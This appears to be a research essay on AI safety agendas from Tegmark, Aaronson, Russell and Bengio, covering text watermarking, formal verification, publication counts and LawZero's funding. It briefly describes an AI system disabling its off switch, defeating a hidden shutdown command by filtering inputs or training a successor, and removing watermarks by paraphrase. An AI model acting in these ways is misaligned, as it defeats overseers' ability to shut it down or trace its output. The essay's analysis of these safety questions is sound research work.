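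They offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated plan to take control, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible.

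The last reply is the weakest, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work and an attacker needs only one that does. A dangerous system could also learn by trial and error, or have an accurate model in a form nobody could inspect.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, without predicting which, and that the verifier could check every possibility. This avoids false confidence but can make the guarantee useless. For example, if customers might join any fragments they buy, a synthesiser passes only if it refuses almost every order.

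The approach looks most promising where designers control most of what matters. They can specify fairly exactly, for example, that nobody should be able to log in without valid credentials, or that a program should still do the same thing after being translated into another programming language. Proofs that software meets such requirements could make it much harder for an AI system to break into computers. They wouldn't show that the system's advice is harmless, because that depends on how people use the advice.

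### Why Aaronson looked for smaller problems

OpenAI approached Aaronson in 2022 because of theorems in his field that show how a weak but trustworthy verifier can question a powerful but untrustworthy prover and detect its false claims. OpenAI's researchers hoped that people could check a superhuman AI in a similar way.

However, the theorems apply to mathematical statements, and it is very hard to turn "the AI not killing humans" into one, as Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him in their weekly calls for the mathematical definition of goodness, and Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it.

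In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), Aaronson said that scientists need either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong. He therefore looked for a part of AI safety to which he could apply a theorem. He settled on detecting machine-written text partly because people had been impersonating others on his blog. Language models would make impersonation, propaganda and cheating on essays much easier, and all of these depend on hiding that a machine wrote the text.

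OpenAI also tried training a classifier to recognise machine-written text. The classifier identified only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, according to Digital Trends. At those rates, if 20 students in a class of 100 had used AI, it would have identified about five of them and wrongly flagged about seven of the others. Aaronson expected classifiers to get worse as language models became better at writing like people.

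### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson changed how the software picks the token without changing the probabilities.

For each candidate token, a secret key and the few tokens before it determine a number *r*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The software picks the token with the largest value of

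*r*<sub>i</sub><sup>1/*p*<sub>i</sub></sup>.

| Token | *p* | *r* | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5<sup>1/0.6</sup> | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7<sup>1/0.4</sup> | 0.41 |

The software picks the second token here, although the model considered it less likely. Over many choices with fresh random numbers, it would still pick the first token 60% of the time. To see why, note that if *r*<sub>i</sub> is random, its result falls below a given value *x* with probability *x*<sup>*p*<sub>i</sub></sup>. Multiplying this for all the other tokens gives *x*<sup>1−*p*<sub>i</sub></sup>, since the probabilities add up to 1. The probability that token *i* wins is therefore

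∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *p*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sup>*p*<sub>i</sub>−1</sup> · *x*<sup>1−*p*<sub>i</sub></sup> d*x* = *p*<sub>i</sub>.

The watermark therefore doesn't reduce the quality of the writing, which surprised people when Aaronson explained it to them.

To detect the watermark, someone with the key recalculates *r* for every token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). They don't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In ordinary text, each token contributes 1 on average. Watermarked text scores higher because the software tends to choose tokens with a large *r*. The second token in the table, for example, contributes ln(1/0.3), or 1.2.

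If the model always had two equally likely options, the average would rise to 1.5. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would then score about 200, give or take 14, and a watermarked one about 300, so the detector could easily tell them apart. But the model often has little choice. After "The ball rolls down the", the next word is almost certain to be "hill". If only one token in five offered a real choice, the watermarked text would score about 220, which an ordinary text could reach by chance. The detector would need 25 times as many tokens to separate watermarked from ordinary text equally well.

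Aaronson proved a general version of this result. The number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the text's average unpredictability, but only with the logarithm of the confidence required. An OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens were usually enough.

### Paraphrase and deployment

The prototype calculated each *r* from a run of five tokens, so changing one token affected at most five runs. A student who replaced every twentieth token would leave at least three-quarters of the signal intact. But he could remove all of it by asking for the essay in French and translating it, or by having another language model paraphrase it. Aaronson didn't know how to prevent this. A watermark in the ideas themselves might survive translation, but nobody knew how to define one precisely.

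The key also has to stay secret. If it were public, anyone could check a text, but a cheat could keep editing until the detector no longer found the watermark. Someone could also forge the watermark to blame OpenAI for a text it didn't produce.

OpenAI hadn't released the watermark when the Wall Street Journal reported on it in August 2024. According to the Journal, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, it had been ready for about a year, and an insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Journal on a survey OpenAI commissioned in 2023, in which people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT's users were less keen, and according to Digital Trends, 69% expected false accusations and 30% said they would drop the chatbot.

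OpenAI gave other reasons in public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company called the watermark trivial to bypass and worried that it would be unfair to some groups, such as non-native English speakers. Aaronson conceded in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that no detector is perfect, but he knew as a professor that most cheats make little effort, which weakens OpenAI's first reason. He thought every company was afraid to act alone because customers might leave for a competitor. A law that applied to all of them would remove that fear, but it wouldn't solve the problem of translation.

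In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson said that OpenAI had never deployed his method. He said Google DeepMind had put something extremely similar into its Gemini models but gave few people access to the detector, so it was of little use to his fellow professors. Google may have developed its version without Aaronson's idea, since he had told Filan in 2023 that other researchers were independently rediscovering parts of it before he had published a paper.

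### After OpenAI

Aaronson continued the work in Austin on a three-year grant. He admitted in the same talk that he still had no systematic answer to what theoretical computer science could contribute to AI alignment, only a collection of problems where it seemed to help.

One of these problems is how to hide an off switch in a network's weights. Cryptographers have argued that they can plant a secret command in some simple networks that nobody can find by examining the weights. Developers could use such a command to shut down a system that was trying to disable its ordinary off switch. But the system could defeat the command without finding it, by filtering everything it receives or training a successor without the hidden switch.

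Another problem, from Paul Christiano, bears on Tegmark's hope for proofs. It concerns a random network that takes 20 binary digits and produces ten numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. An output is bad if all ten numbers are negative. This happens for about one input in 1,024, so one would expect roughly 1,000 bad outputs from the million or so possible inputs. A network with none would be a very unlikely coincidence unless its structure prevented them.

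A single bad input is enough to prove that a network is unsafe in this sense. Christiano conjectures that when a network has no bad inputs, there is also evidence, short enough to check, that it isn't an ordinary random network. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar haven't settled the conjecture, but they worked out which kinds of random network it makes sense for. In some kinds, almost every input gives nearly the same output, so they aren't useful for comparison.

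Aaronson suspects that Christiano is wrong, and that when a network has no bad inputs, the reasons may usually be too complicated for anyone to extract. In that case, the only way to get a proof might be to replace the network with simpler code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

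## Which of these proposals other researchers took up

In the year to November 2025, researchers published far more on understanding and testing existing models than on the new kinds of AI system that Russell, Bengio and Tegmark had proposed. AI companies did adopt a method similar to Russell's, in which models learn from human preferences, but they left out the lasting uncertainty about those preferences that he considers essential.

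### Counting papers and people

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, gives the broadest count. It sorts hundreds of papers and posts into research agendas and estimates how many full-time staff worked on each. These figures are from the survey's website.

| Agenda | Papers and posts | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | 5 | No estimate |
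| Guaranteed safe AI | 5 | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 2 | 1–10 |
| Working out how parts of a network compute | 33 | 100–200 |
| Finding recognisable concepts in a network's activity | 44 | 50–100 |
| Testing what models can do | 34 | Over 100 |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 57 | Over 100 |
| Getting safe work out of models that may be hostile | 22 | 5–50 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |

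The three proposals have 12 entries between them, compared with 202 for all the agendas in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and 183 for those in evaluation. A paper can appear under more than one agenda.

The survey's compilers call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each. They also used only public information. One reader complained that three titles listed for his organisation's agenda didn't exist. The estimates of staff numbers are so wide that guaranteed safe AI could have twice as many people as the search for concepts in networks, or a tenth as many. But the gap in publications is much too large for a few mistakes to explain.

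Adding up the staff counts for the three proposals would also count some people twice, because Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists Tegmark, Russell and LawZero together under *Guaranteed-Safe AI*. One of the papers listed there is a benchmark for "vericoding", in which AI writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and Tegmark is one of its 13 authors.

Arb Research has ties to Bengio's work. His July 2026 paper has 16 authors, four of whom list Arb as an affiliation, and the survey appears on the forum profile of one of the four, Tomáš Gavenčiak. These ties might have biased the compilers toward Scientist AI, but they credited it with the fewest publications of the three proposals. Their staff estimate may even be too low, since the first Scientist AI paper, from February 2025, already had 13 authors, though some may have worked on it only part-time.

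That paper was nine months old when the survey period ended, so outsiders had had little time to build on it. Assistance games had been around for nine years, so having only five publications is a worse sign for them. But publication counts also favour work that is easy to publish. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it, whereas a researcher who wants to build Scientist AI must first invent a way to rewrite the training data. The compilers admit that they mostly find work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

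Nobody can say reliably what share of safety researchers work on these proposals. The survey estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models' behaviour by optimising their output, while *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts only about 600 technical researchers in the whole field. The two counts evidently use different definitions, and a commenter on the second thought it left out dozens of organisations.

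### What the companies adopted

There is no public evidence that any frontier developer trains its main models with assistance games, builds them as Scientist AI or requires a safety proof before running them. Aaronson's watermark came closer to direct use, but OpenAI never released it, and Google may have developed its similar watermark independently.

Learning from human preferences is less directly connected to Russell's work. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Russell's inverse reinforcement learning starts similarly, by inferring a reward from what people do. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoc at Russell's centre, CHAI, groups both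 under teaching models human-aligned objectives.

In the 2017 paper that brought the method to modern neural networks, Paul Christiano and others described it as an assistance game in which the human can act only by stating preferences. But they took their basic procedure from other researchers, who had been training machines on people's rankings for years. Russell helped develop this family of ideas, but companies would probably have found the method without him.

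They also left out an important part of his proposal, the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose 80% of people want short answers and 20% want long ones, and an answer scores 1 if it is the right length and 0 if it isn't. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together will favour short answers, so the chatbot gives them to everybody and scores 0.8 on average. An assistant in Russell's game would allow for the chance that the user is one of the 20%. If asking lowers the score by 0.1, it scores 0.9 by asking first. Today's chatbots sometimes ask too, but because raters rewarded asking, and the reward model's score is still a fixed objective.

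The success of this method doesn't count as a success for Bengio's own ideas, because LawZero designed Scientist AI to avoid training models to please people.

Companies use safeguards similar to Bengio's guardrail. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes classifiers and monitors that block harmful output from a model that may be unsafe, and estimates that over 100 people work on them. But companies were filtering chatbots' output before Bengio described his guardrail, so the similarity isn't evidence that he influenced them. Better evidence would be a company that trained its monitor as he recommends, on data that separate facts from claims and without any reward for the effects of its answers.

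### How the alignment forums responded

Researchers discuss much of this work on LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded, and on the related Alignment Forum. Anyone can reply there within hours, often under a pseudonym, whereas a journal may take months to publish a criticism.

Bengio first proposed the idea in a 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, which a reader reposted on LessWrong the next day. The reader thought the idea was very similar to old proposals for "tool AI" (systems that give people information but don't act by themselves) and linked to an earlier essay against such proposals by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A later post, *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, also compared the idea with oracles. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter covered the idea under a headline about banning AI agents.

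In 2025 Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on LessWrong, along with a job advertisement. They warned readers that they had written it for a broad audience, including people new to AI safety. One critic objected that they distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves.

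The person who replied, apparently a team member, declined to defend the paper's arguments because they were "representative of Yoshua's views rather than mine". They argued instead that a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent the more its training rewards it for outcomes in the world. The critic agreed that this was a matter of degree and called the direction promising, but still expected the safeguards to fail against superhuman systems.

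Bengio and colleagues engage more with earlier work in their July 2026 paper. They cite Stuart Armstrong and James Babcock, who had studied how to confine an oracle, and say that Babcock's work inspired part of their approach. They also answer objections in separate sections. Their central requirement, that training must not reward the effects of answers, is a more exact version of the argument in the LessWrong reply. But the 2025 paper already contained a version of this requirement, so the LessWrong discussion may have changed nothing.

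The debate about guaranteed safe AI began more combatively. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that their approach was necessary and that the main alternatives were inadequate. Andrew Dickson wrote an essay on the limits of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated". One of the paper's authors responded to both by name in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

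After the response, one commenter still asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it. A second commenter thought that most of the plan was too immature to help soon, but that AI could still make ordinary software more secure. The vericoding benchmark fits that narrower aim, so researchers may be taking up the part of the proposal that sceptics found most useful.

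In the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, reviewers judged it much more favourably when they saw a laureate's name. The forum critics were not lenient toward Bengio in this way, though nobody posted the same proposal under an unknown name for comparison. His fame did seem to win him attention. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* cites the importance of Bengio and LawZero as a reason to discuss their ideas, then criticises those ideas. In both debates, less famous colleagues replied to the critics, although Russell had replied to Yudkowsky himself in 2022.

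### Students and colleagues

Some of Russell's closest collaborators now hold influential positions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the first work on assistance games, became a professor at MIT. His co-author Anca Dragan went on to lead safety work at Google DeepMind, where she joined Rohin Shah, a former CHAI doctoral student. Adam Gleave, another former CHAI student, co-founded the safety organisation FAR.AI.

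Many of CHAI's alumni no longer work on its original agenda. The Shallow Review lists Dragan and Hadfield-Menell under assistance games, but it lists Shah under tests for scheming and under debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their claims. Scott Emmons worked with Russell on a version of the off-switch game in which each player sees something the other doesn't, but the review lists him under monitoring models' written reasoning, which doesn't require an assistance game.

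CHAI therefore looks more influential when judged by its people than by the five publications, but some of these researchers would have worked on AI safety anyway, since students who choose a centre for human-compatible AI are probably already interested in the subject. A fairer test would compare the students CHAI narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, counting how many of each were still in the field ten years later.

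Hinton's best-known former student in AI safety is Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Hinton's warnings can't have started Sutskever's interest, because he was already pressing Aaronson for a definition of goodness in 2022, before Hinton became a public critic.

David Krueger may even have influenced his teacher, Bengio. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* said the two talked about alignment many times during Krueger's doctorate in Montreal, and gave Krueger much of the credit for Bengio taking the risk seriously. Bengio himself gives more weight to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but Krueger may be one reason he knew the arguments when those models appeared. Krueger is now a safety researcher in Montreal, and the Shallow Review lists him under Russell's agenda.

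Hinton and Bengio also trained many people who made AI more capable. Sutskever, for example, was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built GPT-4. In October 2026, Bengio urged people at the frontier developers to leave, including some he had trained. Listing only the former students who work on safety makes a scientist's influence look better than it is, because it leaves out those who build the systems he warns about.

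### When a star scientist dies

The best evidence on how one eminent scientist affects a research field comes from the life sciences. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 leading American researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these researchers had worked, and compared those subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

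After a star scientist died, the number of papers by their collaborators fell by 20.7% and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, relative to the change in the comparison subfields over the same years.

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the small percentage rise in everyone else's output outweighed the large percentage fall in theirs. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, collaborators would write about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else would write about 97 instead of 89. The economists estimated that total output rose by 5.2%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

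The growth came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. Much of their work was highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and they were less likely to build on the star's work.

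The stars generally hadn't kept these people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous expert. Entry was strongest where the star had been especially eminent, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

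The study doesn't imply that AI safety would benefit if Bengio and Russell stayed away. The stars in the study had dominated narrow subfields for years, while Bengio joined a field led by other people. He also brought money and attention that might not otherwise have come, so his arrival needn't have the opposite effect of a star's death.

Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently. Most of the life scientists they studied worked in small groups of specialists, whereas AI safety researchers move between universities, nonprofits and companies, and much of their work depends on access to expensive models.

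A similar study of arrivals would be much harder, because a subfield's promise often influences who joins it but is seldom related to when a scientist dies. Still, the fall in collaborators' papers suggests a way to judge Scientist AI in a few years. Other researchers will have taken up the idea if groups with no connection to Bengio are building their own versions. If most of the work still comes from his laboratory and its partners, it will probably shrink when he retires.

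## Money and institutions built around eminent scientists

In the spring of 2024, Yoshua Bengio started work on what became LawZero. By September 2026 Canada and Germany had promised it up to CAD 300 million, although it had not finished the AI system it exists to develop. An unknown researcher with the same idea could hardly have raised so much so quickly. Other senior scientists who entered the field also used their reputations to build institutions, mostly with far less money.

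### LawZero's first year

LawZero opened in June 2025 with a reported US$30 million. *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents* (McIntyre, 2025) lists the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, also gave money. The money was meant to last about 18 months, which implies spending of roughly US$20 million a year.

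Mila, the Montreal AI institute Bengio had founded years earlier, incubated his organization LawZero and then became its operating partner, according to LawZero (2025). LawZero's staff work on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, and many of the researchers have connections to Mila. A founder without such a base would have had to spend part of the first year finding offices, administrators and colleagues.

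In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero didn't disclose the amount, but The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that its total fundraising rose from US$30 million to more than US$35 million. The grant was probably around US$5 million, if no other large gift arrived that summer. LawZero also promoted Scientist AI as a tool for drug discovery, which is closer to the foundation's usual interests than loss of control of AI.

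At LawZero's original rate of spending, its US$35 million would have lasted until early 2027. But the organization was growing, so it needed a much larger funder during 2026.

In January 2026 LawZero announced a board and a Global Advisory Council. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Other prominent members of the two bodies include the former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven, the author Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano. The six know a lot about running organisations and talking to governments, but none is known for machine learning research. They could more easily tell whether LawZero was overspending than whether its central idea had failed. To judge the idea, they would need technical advice from people who don't work for Bengio.

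Pisano's position is also awkward because Mila provides services to LawZero. She would have an interest on both sides if the two organisations disagreed about costs or staff.

### What Canada and Germany promised

The first step toward public money was a statement of interest in February 2026, when the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between Canada and Germany. It introduced the laboratory as "founded by Turing Prize winner Professor Yoshua Bengio".

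The same month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told an audience in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the lab was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff but couldn't yet say how much it wanted from the government.

By July it had about 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, hoped to reach 100 within a year and well over 300 later (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). He was seeking federal money partly to pay for computing power.

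The two governments announced their commitment at a conference in Montreal on 16 September. According to LawZero (2026), the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

The commitment is 300 million Canadian dollars, or about US$214 million at 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, roughly the rate of recent years. The German version of the announcement (LawZero, 2026) gives the sum correctly in the text, but its headline uses US dollars, which overstates the commitment by 40%.

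Germany is to pay half, or CAD 150 million, which the news agency AFP gives as a rounded €100 million in Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. AFP also reports that the German share will support research and development at LawZero's new German site. This is the only specific condition either government has made public.

The announcement contains no payment schedule, technical milestones or figure for money already paid. "Up to" sets a maximum, so LawZero could receive much less. Staged payments would be sensible for such an untested idea, but the wording doesn't show that the governments have agreed to them.

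The governments were interested before the summer's incidents, since the declaration and the letter of intent came five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incidents may still have affected the amount or timing of the funding. LawZero mentioned recent incidents in its announcement, and some ministers spoke of safety.

But the ministers also had economic and political reasons to pay. Solomon wanted AI built "on Canadian terms", the industry minister Mélanie Joly mentioned jobs, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. AFP links closer ties between Canada and Europe to unpredictable American trade policy. Bengio could offer these governments an alternative to American AI as well as a safety project. Some of the same reasons might have led them to fund a Canadian laboratory less interested in catastrophic risk.

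None of the ministers quoted in the announcement cited an experiment. Wildberger called the approach mathematically grounded. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) had publicised a new mathematical framework in July, but nobody has tested the assumptions behind it. rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026) reports that the German digital ministry warned against hoping for simple solutions to the dangers of AI in the week of the announcement.

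### How far the money goes

The full CAD 300 million that both governments have committed to LawZero would pay for many researchers, but it is a modest sum for computing. The Canadian company Cohere is to get up to CAD 240 million in federal money for a CAD 725 million computing project, according to the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. LawZero's CAD 300 million would cover about 41% of that project, and LawZero also has to pay its staff in two countries.

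It therefore probably can't afford to train a model from scratch at the scale of frontier developers. Its immediate plan is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that it might work with companies such as Cohere and perhaps eventually build an entirely new model.

LawZero is a nonprofit, but it intends to develop products to sell. If its customers are AI developers, it will depend partly on companies whose approach Bengio rejects. Ramadori says he would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody needed to buy the product. That would be easier at a donor-funded group of 40 people than at an organisation of 300 that relied on sales.

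LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Nonprofit status protects it from shareholders who want a quick return, but it offers less protection from governments, which could influence LawZero without a board seat if it wants its funding renewed. Governments would supply about 86% of the money if they paid the full CAD 300 million and donors had given only the US$35 million announced in 2025.

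Bengio has a further conflict of interest because he chairs the International AI Safety Report, and two of the governments it informs have promised to fund his laboratory. Nothing suggests that this has affected the report, and its outside reviewers make it hard for one person to slant a finding. But the case for his laboratory is stronger if officials believe that current models are dangerous and that ordinary safeguards don't work, and the report assesses both claims.

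### The institutions before LawZero

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old and relied on volunteers when Elon Musk gave it US$10 million in January 2015. Musk sat on its advisory board, and Tegmark and his co-founders had just collected well-known AI researchers' signatures for the open letter that Russell drafted. That July the institute awarded about US$7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy to 37 projects, chosen from about 300 applications.

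Russell received one of those grants, but so did people without his reputation. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he got his. Two years later he helped apply learning from human preferences to modern neural networks. He was already committed to AI alignment and might have done this work without the grant. Still, his case illustrates why an institute with famous supporters may do more by funding other people than by funding those supporters.

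The institute's largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The creators of a joke currency called Shiba Inu had sent him a huge quantity of it without being asked, and he gave much of it to charity. The institute's share was worth about US$665 million on paper, though selling that many tokens would push the price down and raise less than that. The gift still made the institute much richer than any other organisation linked to these scientists. The institute now pays for fellowships, grants and political campaigns.

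Buterin had been interested in the long-term risks of technology for years, and the rise of a joke cryptocurrency left him with a great deal to give away. The founders contributed by having an established organisation ready to receive the money. Fame in AI research can't explain the institute's fortune, because Tegmark was still mainly known as a cosmologist when it began.

CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, grew more conventionally. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it about US$5.6 million over five years, and in 2021 about US$11.4 million over another five. The two grants total about US$17 million for a decade, less than LawZero expected to spend in its first year. Berkeley and other universities already employed the seven founding co-investigators, so CHAI could spend much of its money on students and postdocs. It also needed far less computing power than LawZero, because its researchers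 worked mainly with theory and small simulations.

Aaronson's group in Austin is even smaller, and most of its mathematics doesn't need expensive hardware, so its funder will lose little money if the group produces nothing useful.

Hinton has lent his name to an annual series of public lectures on AI safety in Toronto but hasn't built a research institution. The lectures give other researchers a large audience and don't require him to manage anyone.

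| Institution and scientist | Started | Main funding | Staff | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (Tegmark and others) | 2014 | US$10 million from Musk in 2015; cryptocurrency worth about US$665 million from Buterin in 2021 | A few dozen | Research grants, fellowships, open letters, political campaigns |
| CHAI (Russell) | 2016 | About US$17 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants | Seven co-investigators at the start, plus students and postdocs | Theory and small experiments; former students now in leading safety posts |
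| Austin alignment group (Aaronson) | By 2025 | A three-year grant | Students and postdocs | Theoretical results |
| LawZero (Bengio) | 2025 | Over US$35 million from donors; up to CAD 300 million promised by Canada and Germany | About 40 in July 2026 | Designs and a safety theorem; no finished Scientist AI |

The institutions also support one another. The Future of Life Institute helped fund CHAI at its launch and later LawZero, and Open Philanthropy gave money to all three. These ties make it easier for a founder to start something new once one funder trusts them. But the ties also make one institution's endorsement of another weaker evidence of quality, and several institutions could lose funding at once if a single large donor changed its priorities.

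### LeCun's billion dollars

Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised US$1.03 billion in 2026 in its seed round (a company's first large sale of shares, often before it has a product). That was about 34 times the size of Bengio's first round and nearly five times the maximum the two governments later promised LawZero.

LeCun and Bengio shared a Turing Award, and each was offering an alternative to today's language models, so scientific standing can't explain much of the gap in their funding. LeCun's investors own part of a company that could become extremely valuable if it works. Nobody can own part of Bengio's LawZero, and if its research succeeded, much of the benefit would go to people who had paid nothing.

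The comparison is imperfect because LeCun raised his money later, when investors were putting more into AI, and he had run a large industrial laboratory. But it shows that funders outside AI safety also pay for eminent scientists' untested ideas. Investors who chose the risk will lose most of the money if AMI Labs fails, whereas taxpayers will bear most of the loss if LawZero does. A government can therefore reasonably ask LawZero to publish results that a company would keep secret.

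### Was the money new?

Philanthropies spent somewhat more than US$100 million on AI safety in 2024, according to rough estimates. These leave out what companies spend on their own models and most of what governments spend. If LawZero received the full CAD 300 million and spent it evenly over five years, it would have about US$43 million a year, around 40% of the 2024 philanthropic total. That would make LawZero, which has one main research idea, one of the largest safety organisations in the world.

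At least some of LawZero's first US$30 million would probably have gone to other AI safety work otherwise, since three of its donors, Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, had funded such work for years. There is no public record of a group that lost a grant because of LawZero, but there wouldn't normally be one, since donors seldom tell applicants who got the money instead.

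The Gates Foundation's grant was more likely to be new money for AI safety, because the foundation didn't regularly fund work on loss of control and had other reasons to be interested in a tool for science. The same may be true of support from the chipmaker Nvidia, which LawZero also lists as a backer, although Nvidia profits from the AI race that Bengio wants to slow.

Most of the government money was probably new to the field too. The ministers presented it as an investment in national AI capacity and could have spent it on data centres or on companies unrelated to safety. Canada had committed CAD 240 million to Cohere before LawZero existed.

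Canada has spent far less on safety research that is not led by a famous scientist. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it was joining a British-led alignment project that offers grants and computing power to researchers in several disciplines. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Canada contributed CAD 1 million of the CAD 29 million total. Canada's half of the LawZero commitment could be worth 150 times that contribution. Bengio sits on the alignment project's advisory board, so the government had the reassurance of his involvement there too.

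LawZero needs buildings and computers, so it should cost more than a contribution to a grant programme. But a 150-fold difference in funding suggests that Canada found it much easier to support a national champion than an open competition whose winners might live anywhere. If so, the CAD 150 million didn't come at the expense of lesser-known safety researchers, who were never likely to get it.

Governments can fund AI safety without first recruiting a famous scientist. The first chair of Britain's £100 million taskforce, set up in 2023, was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Bengio became an adviser only after the government had announced the money.

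### Should funders back a name?

Speed is a good reason to build institutions around eminent scientists. LawZero received a commitment of up to CAD 300 million within 15 months of its launch. If Bengio is right that dangerous systems may be only a few years away, funders can't spend a decade making small grants to find out which researchers deserve large ones. He has already shown that he can choose a neglected research direction, persist with it and train people to work on it, although he did so while making AI more capable.

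A famous founder can also reach people who control budgets. Solomon has appeared at public events with Bengio and has mentioned LawZero alongside Cohere, a company worth several billion US dollars. This access helps the rest of the field if it makes ministers more willing to fund safety research in general, but less so if they believe that funding LawZero has dealt with the problem.

Bengio may help LawZero most in recruitment, because it can't compete with AI companies on pay. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* mentions that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires. A nonprofit has no shares to offer them, though some may now be rich enough to work for less. Machine learning researchers value the chance to work with Bengio, which a nonprofit with an unknown director couldn't offer.

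The same advantage could hurt other safety groups. LawZero has to hire 60 people to grow from 40 staff to 100. There were about 600 technical safety researchers worldwide in the previous year's tally. If all 60 hires were researchers from existing safety groups, LawZero would take about a tenth of the field without making it larger. It would add much more to the field by hiring machine learning researchers who had never worked on safety, and its ties to Mila should help it find them.

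The strongest argument against such a large commitment is that nobody knows whether the idea works. To take invented numbers, if a funder could support ten safety agendas, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%. A single agenda that took all the money would need more than a 40% chance to do better, so the famous scientist behind it would have to be much more reliable about untested ideas than most people are.

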